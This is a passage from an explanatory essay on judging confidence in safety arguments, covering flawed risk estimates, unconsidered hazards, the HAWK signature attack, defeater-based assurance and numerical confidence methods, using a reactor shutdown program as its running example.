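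After RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument for its safety. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Ord and colleagues rightly take this as proof that such arguments can fail. But the corrected analysis put the risk from accelerators even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year. An argument can be flawed and still reach the right conclusion, so the chance of a flaw means little without P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound.

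Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster given a flawed safety argument is the hardest term to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), they asked how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 10⁻⁴, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They saw no substantive argument for so low a figure and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had not published a probability of a black-hole disaster, though one of the safety study's authors had spoken of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. No one could be sure enough of any argument for that number to take it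 as the actual risk.

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument is more likely to raise a tiny stated probability than to lower it, because almost any other value is higher. This is usually right, but *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives an exception. Suppose Bob has one lottery ticket among millions. The lottery may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance of winning stays the same. That chance is based on the symmetry between ticket holders, which doesn't depend on how the lottery works and has no equivalent when a specification is wrong.

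For the shutdown program, the missing term is the chance of failure given that the specification is wrong. To estimate it, the assessor needs another reference class, made up of wrong specifications, and a record of how often each one caused a failure.

### Whether a rough comparison is better than none

Defenders of rough figures reply that somebody has to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with those of the Challenger launch, argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is also an option. An assessor who gave no figure would probably still compare the shutdown program with past cases, but without saying which ones.

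The counter-reply is that the choice of group determines the answer. Suppose the plant may remove the backup if the probability of imperfection is below 3%. The operator can cite the team's record of 2%, the regulator can cite any of the other three groups, and neither can show from the data that their choice is right. In a dispute like this, the number adds little to the argument about which similarities matter.

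But if the threshold were 0.1%, all four groups would lead to the same decision, so the dispute over which to use would not matter. Similarly, in the collider example, the three error rates give risks that differ by a factor of more than 1,000, but all are far above 10⁻⁹. Ord and colleagues apply a similar test to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, which is a hundred times the stated risk.

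An assessor can calculate the probability of error from each plausible group of past cases and see whether the decision changes. This works better for challenging a very low probability than for supporting one. A handful of errors in a few hundred similar programs would cast doubt on a claimed probability of 1 in 10,000. To support that claim at the usual 95% confidence, the assessor would need about 30,000 similar programs, all known to be free of critical faults.

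## Hazards that nobody has thought of

Records of past programs include only the errors that somebody found. The shutdown program may face a danger that is in no record and nobody on the project has considered.

A hazard that nobody has thought of poses a different problem from a listed hazard whose probability is unknown. If the hazard list includes "three pressure channels broken at once", the assessor can look up how often sensors break, test the program with three broken channels, or assume the worst and require a shutdown. But suppose a maintenance procedure makes all four sensors freeze at their last reading, and nobody has thought of this. Then nobody estimates how often it happens, writes a requirement for it, or tests for it except by luck. The proof still succeeds, as it does with any shared fault that makes all four channels read low.

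### The probability of "something else"

Bayes' theorem needs a set of hypotheses that covers every possibility. If the assessor's list might be incomplete, it has to end with an entry such as "the specification is wrong in some other way". Philosophers call this entry the catch-all hypothesis.

Suppose the assessor holds the following beliefs before a review of the specification.

| Hypothesis | Probability before the review | Chance that the review finds nothing |
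|---|---|---|
| The specification is right | 0.90 | 1 |
| It is wrong in a way on the list | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| It is wrong in some other way | 0.01 | x |

The review finds nothing. By Bayes' theorem,

P(specification is wrong) = (0.0009 + 0.01x) / (0.9009 + 0.01x).

If x is 0.01, the answer is about 0.1%. If x is 1, it is about 1.2%, because the review has not reduced the doubt about unlisted errors. The correct x is an average over all the unlisted errors, weighted by how probable each one is. Reviewers might easily miss frozen sensors but would probably notice a pressure limit in the wrong units. To work out the average, the assessor would have to list the errors, which would remove them from the catch-all. Setting x to 1 is cautious, but the 0.01 in the second column has no better basis.

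The catch-all doesn't affect comparisons between listed hypotheses. The review raises the odds of "right" against "wrong in a listed way" from 10:1 to 1,000:1, whatever x is. But the assessor has to include the catch-all to estimate how likely the specification is to be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence makes a hypothesis very probable when it shows that all the credible alternatives are highly unlikely by comparison. The assessor therefore needs some reason to think the list contains all the credible alternatives.

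### Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have a poor record of thinking of all the alternatives. His argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. Scientists often accept a fundamental theory because they have ruled out the rivals they thought of.
2. This method is reliable only if they have probably thought of every serious rival.
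3. In the past they repeatedly failed to think of serious rivals, including theories that later scientists accepted.
4. Today's scientists are probably no better at this.
5. Therefore today's fundamental theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of, and this method doesn't justify believing them.

Newton's theory of gravity illustrates the third premise. The observations that persuaded eighteenth-century astronomers to accept it fit Einstein's theory about equally well, but nobody had thought of Einstein's theory. In a review of the book, Votsis stresses that the available evidence confirmed the missed theories about as well as the accepted ones. The fourth premise is more open to dispute. Stanford's reason for it, as Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) report in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, is that today's scientists are very unlikely to have succeeded where all their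 predecessors failed.

Some critics say the argument is less new than it looks. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes it as a combination of two older arguments, that evidence never singles out one theory and that past theories turned out to be false. This is a weak objection, because an old argument can still be sound. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* makes a stronger one, that history provides no evidence of missed alternatives in any particular field of science. But it accepts that people who believe a theory should give evidence that such alternatives probably don't exist. A safety assessor would need to do the same.

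Engineers who list hazards, deal with each one and conclude that the system is safe are also reasoning by elimination. They have missed hazards before, as the NRC's staff acknowledge. But a reactor with an overlooked hazard may still be safe, whereas a fundamental theory is false if one of its rivals is true. The hazard may never arise, or the design may happen to cope with it. For example, a backup that measures temperature would shut the reactor down if the pressure sensors froze, even if nobody had foreseen that problem. Engineers also have decades of experience with similar plants, so a hazard that one team overlooks may be familiar to another. That experience is much less helpful for a new technology, or for an old one in a new environment.

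In another respect the engineers' position is worse than the scientists'. A physicist who is 95% sure that there are no serious unknown rival theories has answered Stanford, but an assessor who claims that a specification has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong must be at least 99.99% sure that it contains no error of an unlisted kind. Stanford's history shows that people miss things, but it can't show how far short of 99.99% the assessor falls. That would require the rate at which people miss things, and nobody can calculate the rate without knowing how many past lists were complete.

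### Setting probability aside and revising it later

The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that people reserve some probability for a catch-all, which covers the possibilities nobody has thought of. When somebody thinks of a new possibility, its probability can come out of the reserve. If an assessor has reserved 1% and gives frozen sensors 0.4%, then 0.6% remains for hazards still not thought of.

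A reserve allows for hazards missing from the list, but this method doesn't determine how big the reserve should be. With a reserve of 1%, no amount of work on the listed hazards can bring the probability of a wrong specification near 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Rushby's number for faults shared by two channels has much the same role and is just as hard to justify. The reserve also shrinks each time an unlisted hazard is discovered, although finding three in a month would be a good reason to expect a fourth. The assessor can increase the reserve, but again has to decide by how much.

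The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed a rule for revising probabilities when people become aware of a new possibility. The rule moves some probability from the old possibilities to the new one but keeps the ratios between the old ones the same. If the assessor thought a miscalibrated sensor was twice as likely as a pressure limit set too high, it remains twice as likely after somebody thinks of frozen sensors.

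The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that discovering a new possibility can be a reason to change the relative probabilities of the old ones. If the team overlooked frozen sensors, it may have paid little attention to sensors in general, so a miscalibrated sensor should now seem *more* than twice as likely as a wrong limit. A defender of the rule can split the change into two steps, first adding the new possibility and then applying Bayes' theorem to the fact that the team had missed it. This works, but the second step requires an estimate of how often careful and careless teams miss such things.

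Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, also keep the ratios between old hypotheses fixed. They describe the catch-all by a set of probability assignments rather than a single one. When a new theory appears, they split it off from the catch-all, and what remains is the new catch-all. This avoids inventing a value for x, but it makes the probability that the specification is wrong a range too. All these rules apply only after somebody has thought of the new possibility, whereas an assessor signing off the shutdown program needs to know beforehand how likely it is that such a possibility exists.

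### Estimating what is missing from what was seen once

One statistical method does estimate how much remains undiscovered. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the main idea to Alan Turing. Suppose an ecologist catches n animals, and f₁ of the species turn up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

P(the next animal belongs to a new species) ≈ f₁ / n.

To see why, pick one of the n animals at random and pretend that it was caught last. It would have been the first of its species only if no other animal in the sample belonged to that species. This is true of f₁ of the n animals.

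Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the idea to fuzzing. He treated each test input as an animal whose species might be the path it takes through the program or the memory error it triggers. Suppose a tester runs 20,000 random inputs, which follow 150 different paths without causing an error, and eight of the paths occur only once. The chance that the next input follows a new path is about 8/20,000, or 0.0004. If any input that exposed an error would also follow a new path, 0.0004 is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this use of the estimate when a test has found no errors.

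Böhme tried the method on six open-source programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that triggered interesting behaviour, so it does not sample at random, but the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as testing went on. However, they describe only the inputs the fuzzer generates and the errors its tools can recognise. A shutdown program that does nothing while the sensors are frozen doesn't crash, so a fuzzer would not report an error.

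The basic method assumes that the observations are independent random draws from one fixed population, so each kind tends to appear in the sample in proportion to how common it is. Incident reports from working plants might come close to meeting this assumption if operators report every incident. Lists from hazard analysis usually don't, because they contain the hazards that analysts found easy to imagine.

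Suppose five analysts each list 20 hazards, making 100 entries. If they all learned from the same checklist, perhaps only one hazard is unique to a single list, and the estimated chance that another entry would be new is 1%. If they come from five different fields, 15 hazards might each be unique to a single list, and the estimate is 15%. The second group has probably covered more of the real dangers, yet its estimate looks much worse. The calculation measures how close these analysts are to running out of new hazards to list, and analysts who overlook the same hazards run out sooner.

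### The HAWK signature scheme

Cryptographers trust a scheme partly because experts have tried to break it and failed. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking who sent a message, and its designers intended it to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard. In May 2026, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) named it among nine schemes that would advance to a third round of evaluation. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

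In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack on HAWK that effectively halved its key strength, so its keys would have to be twice as long to give the same security. HAWK had by then survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who directed it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

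In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis lowered the estimated work needed to find a secret key for HAWK-512, one of the proposed versions, from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to at most 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many to carry out. They also recovered keys for HAWK-256, a small version published as a challenge, within a few hours on one server. The designers withdrew HAWK, as NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records.

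Researchers had partly anticipated this hazard. HAWK's security depends on hiding a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Anyone can work out a few of the hidden lattice's symmetries, and the formal definition of security has to list all of these. Researchers had already found one missing from the list, and the designers added it. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, then proved that anyone who knew a further symmetry could halve the scheme's bits of security. They took this as evidence that finding one is hard, although they allowed that breaking HAWK might be easier than people assumed. The AI model found such a symmetry a year later.

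Experts had therefore described the danger but misjudged how likely it was. They had missed a way of finding the symmetry. Straznickas and Weis report that all the earlier work of this type they knew of relied on one basic symmetry of the underlying number system, complex conjugation, while the new attack uses another. Whether a hazard counts as one nobody had thought of thus depends on whether people describe it broadly, as somebody finding another symmetry, or narrowly, as somebody finding one by this method.

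Two years without a successful attack is strong evidence that none exists only if reviewers would probably have found one. Here the reviewers shared a habit of thought, so each additional reviewer added less evidence than an independent one would have. The search by AI agents could also have failed. One agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, and the search succeeded because a second agent kept working on it.

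The review record also contained more information than "no attack found". Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Van Gent thought in hindsight that only one modest step had been missing. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), submitted to the cryptography preprint archive two days after Anthropic's announcement, describes a weaker attack by a different route. A participant in the discussion of NIST's announcement quoted its report as calling HAWK's security assumptions "relatively novel", which in hindsight was a more useful warning than the number of years the scheme had survived.

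Reviewers can also raise false alarms. In June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues published an attack on HAWK, then found that a counting mistake had made it look much faster than it was. An assessor who treats every reported flaw as real will therefore also make mistakes.

One case cannot show how often two years of review miss a serious weakness. HAWK became well known because the attack succeeded, and Anthropic gives no count of schemes that withstood a similar effort. HAWK was also riskier than most schemes, since its designers had pushed for efficiency and Ducas says they went "one step too far". The result is also hard to apply to reactors, because anyone can check an attack on HAWK-256 by running it to see whether it recovers the key, but no such test can confirm that a list of reactor hazards is missing an entry.

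## Confidence as the removal of reasons for doubt

An assessor who can't say how likely an error is may still know which errors the team has looked for and ruled out. Some engineers think this knowledge is a better basis for confidence than a probability. They list specific reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters, and try to remove them one at a time. Confidence that grows in this way is called eliminative confidence.

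A regulator who reads that nobody checking the shutdown specification has yet considered broken sensors knows what to ask for next. A 1 in 10,000 chance that the specification is wrong doesn't give the regulator that information, because it doesn't show what anyone checked.

### From Bacon to Cohen

Francis Bacon proposed reasoning by elimination as a scientific method in 1620. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, recounts that Bacon derided arguments that only list favourable cases. To explain heat, a scientist was to list cases where heat occurs, similar cases where it doesn't, and cases where it varies in degree, and then reject every explanation that didn't fit all three lists. Bacon planned to define the method more precisely in a later volume but never did.

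In the 1970s the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned the idea into a system of grades. One of his examples was Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Bees that return to food on a blue card might be following its shape or smell, so von Frisch varied those too. In Cohen's system, researchers rank such variables by how likely they are to refute a hypothesis of that kind. Each test varies everything the earlier tests varied, plus the next variable in the ranking. A hypothesis that passes the first three of five tests has a "Baconian probability" of 3 out of 5.

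A hypothesis with a grade of 4 is better supported than a similar one with a grade of 3, because it has passed every test the other has passed and one more. Repeating a test cannot raise the grade, but it can lower it by exposing an earlier mistake.

### Three kinds of defeater

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, applied elimination to assurance cases. They sorted defeaters by what they attack:

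- A *rebutting* defeater attacks the claim. If it is true, the claim is false.
- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence. If a proof turns out to be about an older version of a program, it no longer supports the current version, though that version may still be safe.
- An *undercutting* defeater attacks the inference. The evidence is sound, but the claim might be false anyway.

Suppose the claim is that the shutdown program will shut down the reactor whenever the pressure is too high. The evidence is a series of simulated demands and a proof that the source code meets the formula. An assessor might list these defeaters.

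| Defeater | Kind | What the team did | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program fails to act in a simulated accident | Rebutting | Ran 10,000 simulated demands without a failure | Removed |
| The proof tool accepted an invalid proof | Undermining | Checked the proof with a second, separately written tool | Removed |
| The proof is about an older version | Undermining | Compared the version records | Removed |
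| The compiler changed what the program does | Undercutting | Verified the compiled machine code | Removed |
| The formula leaves out a condition that requires a shutdown | Undercutting | Nothing yet | Open |
| The four sensors could share a fault and all read low | Undercutting | Nothing yet | Open |

The team has removed four of the six defeaters, which Goodenough and colleagues would write as 4|6 and read as "four out of six". The score can't be reduced like a fraction, because 2|3 would mean that the assessor had identified only three doubts and that one was still open. A score of 0|6 would mean that the team had removed no doubts, not that the claim was false, and 6|6 would mean only that no *identified* doubt remained.

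The method also requires engineers to say what each piece of evidence is for. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein consider the keypad of a medical device. Logs without user errors show that the key markings are clear only if the logs are accurate, there were enough trials, and the users and conditions were typical. The example leaves the doubts about users and conditions open, whereas an ordinary safety case might have cited the logs without raising these doubts.

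### What a probability leaves out

Goodenough and colleagues compare the two kinds of confidence using a program with four blocks of code. One successful test runs three of the blocks. They consider only errors that make a block fail every time it runs, and they suppose that each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one. The probability that the program has no such errors is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996, before the test and 0.999 after it. The Baconian score for the same doubts rises from 0|4 to 3|4.

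They find the second description more insightful because the probability was already high and hardly changed. But someone deciding whether to run the program needs the 0.999, while knowing that one block has never run is necessary for choosing the next test. The score's advantage is that it can be calculated without an error rate, which would be hard to find for specifications.

Useful evidence can also leave the score unchanged. If the defeater is "more than one failure has been observed in 15,000 tests", 15,000 successful tests remove it, and another 15,000 don't raise the score. In conservative Bayesian inference, the additional successes would lower the worst-case failure probability. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people want to know how likely a system is to be safe. They suggest writing the probability into the claim, as in "the system is safe with 99.99% probability", and then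 listing reasons to doubt the claim, but engineers still have to find evidence for the 99.99%.

### Why the count is not a measurement

The score depends on how the assessor divides the doubts. One assessor might split the doubt about the proof tool into five, one each for errors in its parser, kernel, libraries, settings and hardware. The second tool removes all five. Another assessor might instead split the doubt about the formula into five, one for each broken channel and one for several broken at once.

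| How the assessor lists the doubts | Removed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original list | 4 of 6 | 2 |
| Doubt about the proof tool split into five | 8 of 10 | 2 |
| Doubt about the formula split into five | 4 of 10 | 6 |

The evidence is the same in every row of the table. Goodenough and colleagues found the same effect in their own example, the four-block program. It has only two paths, so the single test scores 3|4 if the assessor counts blocks and 1|2 if the assessor counts paths. They warned against comparing such scores, and in 2013 they advised looking mainly at the doubts that remain. Following that advice solves the problem in the second row but not in the third, where the number of open doubts rises from two to six.

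Graydon traces the problem to a change in what the numbers mean. Cohen's grades were ranks, like finishing positions in a race. The gap between first and second may be much larger than the gap between second and third, so adding or averaging positions makes no sense. Cohen rejected the idea of simply counting the tests that a hypothesis had passed, partly because some variables matter much more than others. Goodenough and colleagues kept the notation but dropped the fixed order of tests and the rule that each test includes the earlier ones. They also add scores, so in the four-block example, 3|4 for the claim, 1|1 for the inference and 0|3 for the evidence become 4|8 overall.

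Graydon illustrates the objection with two doubts about a software test report. The testers may have tested the wrong version, or a random memory error may have altered the report while somebody was typing it. The second is so unlikely that some readers would find it absurd, yet each counts as one doubt. Goodenough and colleagues had answered this kind of worry by saying that developers would leave trivial doubts off the list. But two honest analysts can still divide the same doubt differently, and Graydon knew of no study showing that such differences are small enough to ignore.

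The danger increases when people use the counts in further calculations. Graydon describes a proposal by Duan and colleagues that converts the counts into a probability distribution and treats 8 out of 10 doubts removed as giving more confidence than 4 out of 5. An analyst could turn 4 out of 5 into 8 out of 10 by splitting every doubt in two.

AI can now produce long lists of defeaters with little effort. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) works with 171 AI-generated defeaters for just two assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from damage. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording each defeater's severity and the reason for including or dismissing it.

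Some comparisons are still valid despite these objections. If two teams start with the same list of doubts about similar controllers, and one removes every doubt the other removes plus one more, its case is better supported. But if each team has removed a doubt that the other has not, someone has to judge which doubt matters more.

### Leaving no credible doubt

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby avoid most of the problems with counting by setting a stricter standard, which requires an argument to be indefeasible. The team must have considered and answered all credible objections thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision. Developers and assessors can also use this standard to decide when to stop.

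The idea comes from the theory of knowledge. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, uses Bertrand Russell's example of a person who looks at a clock that reads two. It is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person's belief is true and they have a reason for it, yet it doesn't seem to be knowledge, because learning that the clock had stopped would destroy the reason. A true belief that a program is safe is similar if it rests on a proof from an unsound tool. Since nobody can know every fact, in practice Rushby requires only that nobody can imagine new information that would change the verdict.

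Bloomfield and Rushby let a team resolve a defeater in three ways: refute it, confirm it and change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt too small to matter. Until then, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported. One open doubt is enough to block acceptance, so splitting it into five doesn't change the verdict.

In the shutdown example, the team would investigate the doubt about the formula and find that the formula ignores broken channels. It would rewrite the formula so that a broken channel counts as a vote for shutdown, change the program and prove it again. The defeater would no longer apply to the new version, but the team would keep a record of it for later reviewers. For the shared sensor fault, the team could add a different kind of sensor or argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

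Every step of the argument must also be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. "The team dealt with hazards A, B and C, so the reactor is safe" is not deductive, because there may be a hazard D. The team must add the claim that the list is complete and support it with evidence, such as the method of hazard analysis, how carefully the analysts applied it and how well the method has worked before. Critics say that nobody can know the list is complete, because it may omit hazards nobody has thought of. Rushby agrees that certainty is impossible, but replies that stating the claim shows reviewers what to challenge, whereas a looser argument can hide the gap.

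This is a good reason to write the claim down, but it doesn't make the claim true. McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, argues that advocates of elimination have mostly given only practical reasons for trusting their initial list of possibilities. An assessor who cites the past success of a hazard analysis method also faces the reference class problem.

### Whether "credible" and "negligible" hide probabilities

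A reviewer who dismisses the memory error in Graydon's example as not credible does so because it is very unlikely. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for residual doubts is explicit about likelihood, requiring the team to show for each doubt that the likelihood of having wrongly accepted it, combined with the worst possible consequences, is below some threshold of concern.

Some doubts pass this test without any estimate of likelihood. Bloomfield and Rushby mention warnings about programming style, which may be trivial however many there are. The sensor fault does need an estimate, because its worst consequence is a damaged reactor core. If the shutdown program's target pfd is 10⁻³, an assessor who accepts this doubt as negligible implies that all four sensors will read low on far fewer than one demand in 1,000. Maintenance records might support that, but a target of 10⁻⁷ would require far fewer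 than one demand in 10 million, which no plant's records could support.

This approach can also depend on how doubts are counted. Bloomfield and Rushby classify some residual doubts as minor, meaning that each is acceptable but many together might not be, and remark that "10 might be OK, but not 100". An assessor can therefore change the result by merging or splitting minor doubts.

Their defence is that they never meant to do without probability. They object to using it to judge whether an argument has gaps, which they consider a question of logic. Rushby confines uncertainty to the evidence, where reviewers can examine it. He recommends measuring the strength of evidence E for a claim C by

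[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)].

Suppose E is a review that finds no errors, and C is the claim that the specification is right. If the reviewer would miss 10% of wrong specifications and never raises a false alarm, the measure is (1 − 0.1) / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.82. If the reviewer shares the authors' misunderstanding and would miss 80%, it is about 0.11. The formula doesn't require a starting probability that the specification is right, which helps when nobody has a good one. But without that probability, the measure can't show how much doubt remains, even when the evidence is strong. After the first review, the chance that the specification is wrong is 0.1% if it started at 1%, and 9% if it started at 50%.

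Rushby concedes that credible values for such formulas are hard to find and that skilled people will usually decide without calculating. He adds that some doubts are not matters of degree. If the testers used the wrong version of the program, more tests of that version won't help, and the team must rule out the mistake. The method can work without a number for doubts of this kind, provided the check is reliable. He challenges those who reject probability altogether to give an equally credible explanation of how certification achieves such low failure rates.

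This answers the charge of inconsistency, but judgements about residual doubts with severe consequences still rely on unstated probabilities. An assessor who calls such a doubt "negligible" is claiming that its probability is small without saying how small. Stating the implied limit would let others challenge it.

### What the method can and cannot decide

A verdict reached by eliminating doubts is in some ways easier to test than a probability of error. One new fact can overturn the verdict that no credible doubt remains, long before an accident. If a reviewer notices that the formula ignores broken channels, that verdict was wrong, but an estimated error probability of 1 in 10,000 could still be correct. However, assessors would need to know how often earlier verdicts had failed to judge how far to trust the next one.

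Evidence also has a definite role, because each item counts only for the doubts it removes. But the method has no rule for how much evidence is enough to remove a doubt. Two assessors with different lists of doubts can see exactly where they differ, which is more useful than learning that one puts the probability at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 10,000. However, they may still produce very different lists from the same evidence.

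The method is most useful for deciding what to investigate next. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example from an AI safety case. One branch of the case is an argument that the model lacks dangerous abilities. An open defeater is that AI may use strategies with no human counterpart, so comparing it with people could understate the risk. A count of such defeaters would not show how much they matter to the case. Many would defeat it if it relied on this branch alone, but it relies mainly on controls and other safeguards, so they matter less and, according to the paper, there are strong reasons to drop the branch.

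The method is much less useful when safety has to be weighed against cost. Suppose the plant can afford only one of a new kind of sensor and an independent review of the formula. The list shows that both doubts are open, but not which purchase would reduce the risk more. It also doesn't show whether a reactor program with two open doubts is safer than a flight-control program with three. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a qualitative defeater's effect as binary, since it either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged.

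A strict standard makes it harder to relax the requirements for less dangerous systems. Rushby notes that removing a supporting claim to save money makes an indefeasible argument defective, not just slightly weaker. Developers can instead accept weaker evidence, such as fewer tests, but he admits that how much confidence is lost is difficult to say. Bloomfield and Rushby add a probability calculation for such trade-offs, while keeping indefeasibility and the search for defeaters as their main criteria.

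## Calculating confidence through a safety argument

An engineer who wants to save money on a safety argument, for example by halving the number of tests, needs to know how much each saving would reduce confidence in the system's safety. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to calculate this. They treat an assurance case as a tree, with the evidence at the bottom, a claim about the whole system at the top, and smaller claims, called subclaims, in between. Assessors give each piece of evidence a confidence value, and a formula then calculates a value for each claim from the values below it.

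### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

Suppose the claim that the shutdown program is safe depends on 20 subclaims, all of which must be true, and the assessor is 99% confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, then by the product rule the probability that all of them are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

If the subclaims might be dependent, the assessor can add the doubts instead. With twenty subclaims and 1% doubt in each, the total is 20%, so confidence in the conclusion is at least 80%. Like Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule for two channels, this bound holds for any form of dependence.

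Both results fall quickly as an argument grows. By this rule, keeping the total doubt about 20 subclaims to 1 in 10,000 requires an average doubt of no more than 1 in 200,000 per subclaim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both rules to a small part of an argument that an AI model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. The part had seven components, and each needed about 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. They expected this to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about future events.

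Bloomfield and Rushby proposed these rules but no longer recommend them for general use. The rules always give very low confidence in the top claim, and the result hardly depends on how the argument is organised. Twenty subclaims might deal with 20 different hazards or be 20 checks of the same fact. Each additional check should increase confidence in that fact, but both rules reduce it.

Barrett and colleagues still multiply confidence values for steps that build on each other. In one example, a dangerous AI function will be out of service within a week if its developers detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case and take the system offline, each by a deadline. The confidence values for these steps are 48%, 81% and 56%, respectively. Each value is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so multiplying them is correct and gives about 22%. The other rule, which adds the doubts,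 gives no confidence because they total more than 100%.

### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory

A Bayesian network can represent dependencies between statements that are lost when their probabilities are simply multiplied. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement and each arrow shows that one statement affects the probability of another. The assessor supplies a table of conditional probabilities for each node, and software applies Bayes' theorem to the whole network.

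Suppose the shutdown specification has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the program passes its tests. If the testers took their expected answers from the same specification, a program built to a wrong specification might pass 90% of the time, and the chance of a wrong specification falls only to 4.5%. If they worked out the answers independently, such a program might pass only 10% of the time, and the chance falls to about 0.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby built a larger network of this kind, with probabilities that they said were "plucked from the air". By varying the numbers, they found that a weak point was the source of the expected answers, which their original argument had assumed to be correct.

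A probability of 0.5 may mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory separates these cases by letting an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. A reviewer might assign 0.7 to "the specification is right", 0.1 to "it is wrong" and the uncommitted 0.2 to "it is one or the other". The reviewer's *belief* that it is right is 0.7, and the *plausibility* that it is right is 0.9, which is 1 minus the belief that it is wrong.

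Dempster's rule combines two reviewers' opinions by multiplying each share of one reviewer's belief by each share of the other's. It discards the products in which one reviewer says "right" and the other says "wrong", then scales up the rest to total 1. If both reviewers hold the opinion above, their combined belief that the specification is right is about 0.90, and only 0.05 remains uncommitted. The rule assumes that the reviewers have independent evidence, so it overstates the support if they share a misunderstanding. Bloomfield and Rushby take the many proposed alternatives to the rule as a sign that researchers have not settled how to apply the theory.

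### Graydon and Holloway's review

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016; journal version 2017), written for NASA, examined 12 proposals from 15 papers. Five of the proposals used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a close relative, and one used weighted averages.

For each proposal, they looked for evidence that the results were trustworthy enough to use in deciding whether a system should enter service. Most papers offered only an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer. One team had run an experiment with 31 master's students, but apparently used the same answers to set the method's parameters and to check its accuracy. Another had shown its method to 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but this is only evidence of what the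 experts expected.

Graydon and Holloway then tried to reproduce each published example and change it until the answer became implausible. They kept the original weights and formulas where they could, so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the method. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 proposals. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and one had an unsuitable example.

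One counterexample is a Bayesian network that Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng published in 2012. It represents the argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. With 90% confidence that the listed hazards were eliminated and 99.9% confidence that the list is complete, the network calculates 89.996% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.404%. (Bloomfield and Rushby's account of this example mistakenly gives 0.01% instead of 0.1%.) Someone who has almost no confidence that a hazard list is complete should not be 86% confident in a safety argument based on it. The cause is a table of conditional probabilities that the network's designers called "very arbitrary". The published results imply that the table gives even an incomplete list a 96% chance of counting as adequate.

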